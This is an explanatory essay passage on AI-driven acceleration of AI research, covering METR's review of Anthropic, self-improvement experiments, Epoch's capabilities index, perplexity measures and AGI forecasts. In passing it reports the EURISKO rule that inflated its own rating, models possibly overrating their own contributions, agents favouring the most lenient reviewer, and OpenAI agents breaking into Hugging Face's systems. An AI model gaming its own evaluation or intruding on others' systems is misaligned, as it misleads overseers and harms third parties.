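Shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could have the same effect. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until another part limits overall progress.

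### How much AI research does AI do?

The most quoted measure comes from Anthropic, which said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Critics cite the 26% figure in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. A model that overrates its own contributions would inflate the share, so outside raters should check a sample. The rise from February to August is better evidence than the 26% figure itself, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

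OpenAI also has an index, which covers tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights, so the score doesn't mean that Sol can do 57.9% of a researcher's job.

Companies also report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Google's share is over 75%, but Huxiu's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* reports that only 11.9% of the company's pull requests involved little human interaction. A person can direct, correct and test code without typing any of it, so the share that AI writes is weak evidence of how much of the work AI could do alone.

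In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If the new code is longer or less useful, the estimate would be lower. He calls the estimate his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

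None of these measures shows AI choosing what to study. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. This agrees with the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering for two research papers but judged their own results badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that when automated reviewers disagreed about a draft, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

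### What people said in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that progress had become "drastically faster". Yet the same month his company reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Both can be true, because a 50% increase would be drastic to anyone working there but still fall short of a doubling. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September.

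The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were among those who signed a paper dated 28 September. Exame reported that the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A forecast of how long a project AI can finish doesn't establish that each generation of AI will speed up the next enough to meet the feedback condition.

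### METR's November report

On 5 November METR published the best outside evidence so far, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

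METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. That is nearly double, so METR's estimate is closer to Anthropic's September statement than the headlines suggested.

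METR was more critical of Anthropic's earlier reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February assessment of the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

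Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and part of the measured acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Salvaggio points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

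The index is also limited to tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

In informal polls, employees reported far bigger gains. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At face value, a doubling would exceed the 15% threshold unless the newer model was at least four or five index points better. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and an employee who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

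Even a confirmed doubling would not meet the feedback condition, because research could speed up once, when good coding agents arrive, and then continue at the new pace. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing, so its results can't show what would happen if only AI were improving.

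Other companies have described similar changes since October. The *2027* post quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also says that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant that a model helped each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, which would make it valuable but still an assistant.

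### Experiments with fixed inputs

Small experiments can test the loop more directly, because researchers can hold everything else constant. An improvement counts as recursive only if the system keeps it and then becomes better at finding the next one. A model that gets a better answer by thinking longer hasn't improved itself, because the extra thinking doesn't change the model.

AIDE², a system that rewrites its own harness, ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements. The later versions also did better on tasks they had not seen. But nobody has shown that the later versions were better at improving another system, as recursion requires, and the underlying language model never changed. In Self-Rewriting, a different experiment, a mid-sized model edited its own internal numbers. It improved over eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar maths problems,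 while smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

These loops depend on an accurate measure of improvement. In the early 1980s, the program EURISKO rated its own rules by how useful they were, and one rule earned a high rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers of other good rules. A system that improves itself by such a measure gets better at inflating its score. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) names the quality of feedback as a central constraint. It finds that, in limited settings, some systems have improved how they make later changes, but no study has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

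A direct test of a self-improvement loop would give the old and improved versions of a system the same budget and have each improve a third system. The loop would be working if the improved version consistently produced the better result and its successors did better still.

### Would the loop produce superintelligence?

A self-sustaining loop might still produce a system much narrower than Bostrom's definition requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the wider economy. The loop depends only on the research abilities. AI could therefore keep improving at programming, mathematics and tuning its own training, perhaps until it was superhuman at AI research, while remaining poor at work whose results are hard to check.

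The loop is therefore a poor test of superintelligence. A laboratory could automate its research with human-level agents and then run into diminishing returns. People could also, in principle, build a superintelligence through ordinary research, without a self-sustaining loop.

Progress on narrow tasks could still lead to broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from few examples and keep learning after release. A model with that ability could learn office work, or almost any other job, much as a new employee does. So far, agents mostly keep notes instead of learning in this way.

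## Telling steady progress from a decisive break

People who say that AGI has arrived often mean that AI has changed abruptly, while those who disagree often point to a chart on which progress follows a straight line. Observers use three tests for a break, usually without saying which one they have in mind:

- A departure from trend, when some measure of ability rises faster than its past growth predicts.
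- A functional threshold, when a system starts doing a job well enough to be worth using.
- Visible consequences outside the laboratory, for example in jobs, prices, science or crime.

These tests can disagree about the same models. Willison (2026) quotes a February comment that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", which describes a threshold. But GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model of that December, scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost exactly on the trend line of 155.0. McKinsey's survey the following August also showed no break, as the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings from AI had not changed in a year.

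All of this can be true at once. Errors add up over a long job, so a small gain in accuracy can make an agent worth using. Firms may still need years to reorganise around it.

### Working the trend test

No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra. Tests that suited GPT-4 are too easy for Astra, and GPT-4 would score near zero on tests that are hard for Astra. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into its index, using a method from exam design. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is:

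score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Astra came out 392 days later and scored 167, a rise of about 15.8 points a year. A rise of 15 points a year would have brought the best score to about 166. That one-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, which held the record on 1 September, runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

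Epoch fitted its own trend line before Astra's release. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 165.3 on Astra's release date. Nine in ten new records on that date should fall between 162.0 and 170.8, so Astra counts as ordinary progress. On a different composite index, run by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 53, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

A convenient starting point can make the rise look steeper. The best score rose at a rate of 19 points a year from Fable 5 in June to Astra, but at 14.5 points a year when measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April. The rate from June is higher mainly because Fable 5 had barely beaten GPT-5.5 Pro.

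GPT-4 stood out much more when it was new. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

Epoch did find one break in the trend, in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best score had been rising by about 6 points a year and has risen by 14 a year since. If the old rate had continued, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 145.

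The break was hard to see at first. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, when an unusually good model of the older kind could have reached 137.7. The best score wasn't clearly above the old range until December, when o1 scored 142.7. GPT-6.2 Astra's score alone likewise can't rule out that it is the first model on a steeper trend. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra matches Anthropic's Fable on the index, but doesn't give the score. In late November, any score up to about 174 would still have fitted Epoch's trend.

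### Sudden jumps on single tests

MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* lists Astra's record on the index alongside its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. The two results suggest opposite conclusions about whether there has been a decisive break. R&D World notes that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

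A steady rise in ability can produce a jump like this. In Epoch's formula, the score hardly moves while a model's ability is far below the difficulty of the test, then climbs quickly and flattens near the top. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in March, had an index score of 155.0 and got 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. A curve through that result and Astra's gives these predictions:

| Index score | Predicted ARC-AGI-3 score |
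|---|---|
| 155 | 0.5% |
| 158 | 2% |
| 161 | 8% |
| 164 | 28% |
| 167 | 63% |
| 170 | 88% |

Each row represents about two and a half months of ordinary progress. The curve predicts 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, close to its actual score of 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 had almost the same index score as Sol but got 30.16%, far above the curve, so it must have had some advantage at these games that the index doesn't capture.

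The squared scoring rule also makes progress look more sudden, because halving the number of moves can quadruple a model's score for a level.

A student who improves steadily all year may still go from failing an exam to passing it in one term. Similarly, a jump in AI scores on one test is weak evidence that overall progress has sped up. But the jump can still mark a functional threshold if the test resembles work people need done.

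### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case for tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before developers teach it to follow instructions or reason at length. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

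log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

In Pachocki's figures, lower is better. The table converts them into the typical probability a model gave to the right token, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
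| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences multiply over a long text. For a file of 1,000 tokens, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 makes the probability the model gives the whole file about 2 × 10¹⁷ times higher. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, so the figures are direct evidence only of how well the model predicts code.

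Perplexity and Epoch's index show breaks in different years. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the index's 2024 break. This is probably because reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity then improved rapidly in 2026, while Epoch's index stayed on its trend line. Better pretraining may have made up for slowing gains from other sources, or produced abilities that the benchmarks don't measure.

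Part of the pattern could also be a measurement error, which Toby Ord suspects and thezvi doubts. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the chart would understate the progress of later models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests measuring bits per byte, which would allow comparisons between models that split text differently. Microsoft has already reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code sample, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies split text the same way, so those figures are directly comparable.

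Perplexity is also a poor guide to when a threshold will come. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68. Good mathematics appeared at 0.76, but almost everything about these models improves over time, so this doesn't show that lower perplexity caused it. Any text is also partly unpredictable, so perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. Near that floor, progress would appear to slow even if each small drop in perplexity brought a large gain in ability.

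Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on a perplexity score that none will pass until they can monitor their models better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he didn't propose a first limit or a date, and researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

He attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and less to automation. In April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, he had called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Yet GPT-5.5 Pro was then about a point and a half above Epoch's trend line, so his remark has to be read against what he expected.

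### Whether AGI is a milestone

Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who measured the reliability of agents, and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because observers could see that the weapon worked, and it soon affected war and diplomacy. The effects of a general AI system would depend on firms finding uses for it, reorganising work and satisfying regulators, which took decades with electricity. They therefore expect no sudden change in the economy when a system crosses any given threshold of ability.

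OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), for example, notes that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test and that "not much about the world changed". If consequences lag behind ability by years, an economy that has changed little is weak evidence about what the newest systems can do.

The argument is weaker for harm, which doesn't always depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without any customer having to buy or install them.

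People who expect automated research to be a threshold also reply that an AI laboratory can use its own system as soon as it is ready, without having to persuade customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

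Pachocki applies a version of this reply to pretraining. He argues that researchers in his field have often missed simple ideas for years, so a model good enough to find them might produce many advances in quick succession, "as soon as 2027". He bases this on what he saw in mathematics, but acknowledges that machine learning relies more on experiments, which take time and computing power.

This reply to Kapoor and Narayanan applies only inside the laboratory. Hospitals would still adopt the resulting models at their own pace, unless the models were capable enough to need far less adaptation. The intern has not yet produced a visible break, and OpenAI calls its measurements of research automation preliminary.

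### Forecasts and what they forecast

Published forecasts of AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two AGI questions with forecast dates four years apart.

| Forecaster | What would have to arrive | Date | When the forecast was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |
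| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI, which does the cognitive tasks people typically do | 50% chance by 2028 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test and two written tests and learns an old video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI, which he has defined as all human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
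| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | A system that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation at limited cost | 2047 | April to May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | April to May 2026 |

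The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

Legg's forecast may have risen since September. That month he was "comfortable" with 50% and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November Inc. Russia reported that he had raised the figure to 65% after a series of scientific results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The article doesn't quote him or say whether he meant minimal AGI. If the report is right, the increase is moderate.

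His definition has been stable for longer. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, he said that a machine would be AGI if people could not, with some effort, find a cognitive task on which it performed worse than humans. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes a stricter version of this test, in which teams with full access to the system would search for weaknesses for months. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI.

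Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has shortened his timeline much more. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, in May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He also said that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments and economists to take the technology seriously, so his public statements are partly advocacy.

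The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on METR's time horizons. In April 2026, its researchers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Their first milestone is an automated coder that could replace a leading laboratory's programmers, which is much narrower than AGI. The State of AI Report's "AGI 2027" prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

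80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure it with simulated vending machines and with AI managers that run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Two forecasters can accept the same benchmark scores, yet the one who expects the gap to close soon can give a much earlier date for AGI.

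Among the sceptics, Marcus wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, around the beginning of June 2026, that AGI would not arrive this decade. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, defined AGI as a system that could do any economically valuable task as well as a person, and said in October 2025 that it was about a decade away. His estimate predates most of the results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3.

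### Predictions that failed

Some optimists have already been wrong. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AGI, which he defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, would probably arrive the following year or within two years, but it had not arrived by the end of April 2026.

Anthropic's forecast has not yet reached its early 2027 deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt it. Claude's mathematics could help meet the forecast's standard in one discipline, but Anthropic specified most disciplines, including biology and engineering.

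Forecasters have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results only cover benchmarks, so the 2050 date could still be right if whole occupations prove much harder to automate.

Marcus has a mixed record. In an October 2025 keynote, according to R&D World, he argued that the gains from larger models and more data had begun to fade, and cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. He was right about Llama 4, whose Maverick version was about 12 points below Epoch's trend line for the best models. He had also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and it did. But GPT-5 was on the trend line when it came out, and the best score rose another 17 points over the next 13 months.

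OpenAI's perplexity figures support part of his case, because they suggest that pretraining improved little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and that most of the progress came from other methods. Pretraining then improved sharply in 2026, though he had thought its gains were exhausted. Judging by the Princeton results on reliability, his older claim that larger models would not solve the core problems has held up better.

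Marcus and Hassabis agreed on a definition of AGI. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI must be able to do what Einstein did with general relativity and what Picasso did in painting, and Marcus endorsed that standard when he ruled out AGI this decade. Hassabis's latest forecast will fail if no system meets the standard by the end of 2029, and Marcus's will fail otherwise. They would still have to agree on who judges whether a system's painting meets it.
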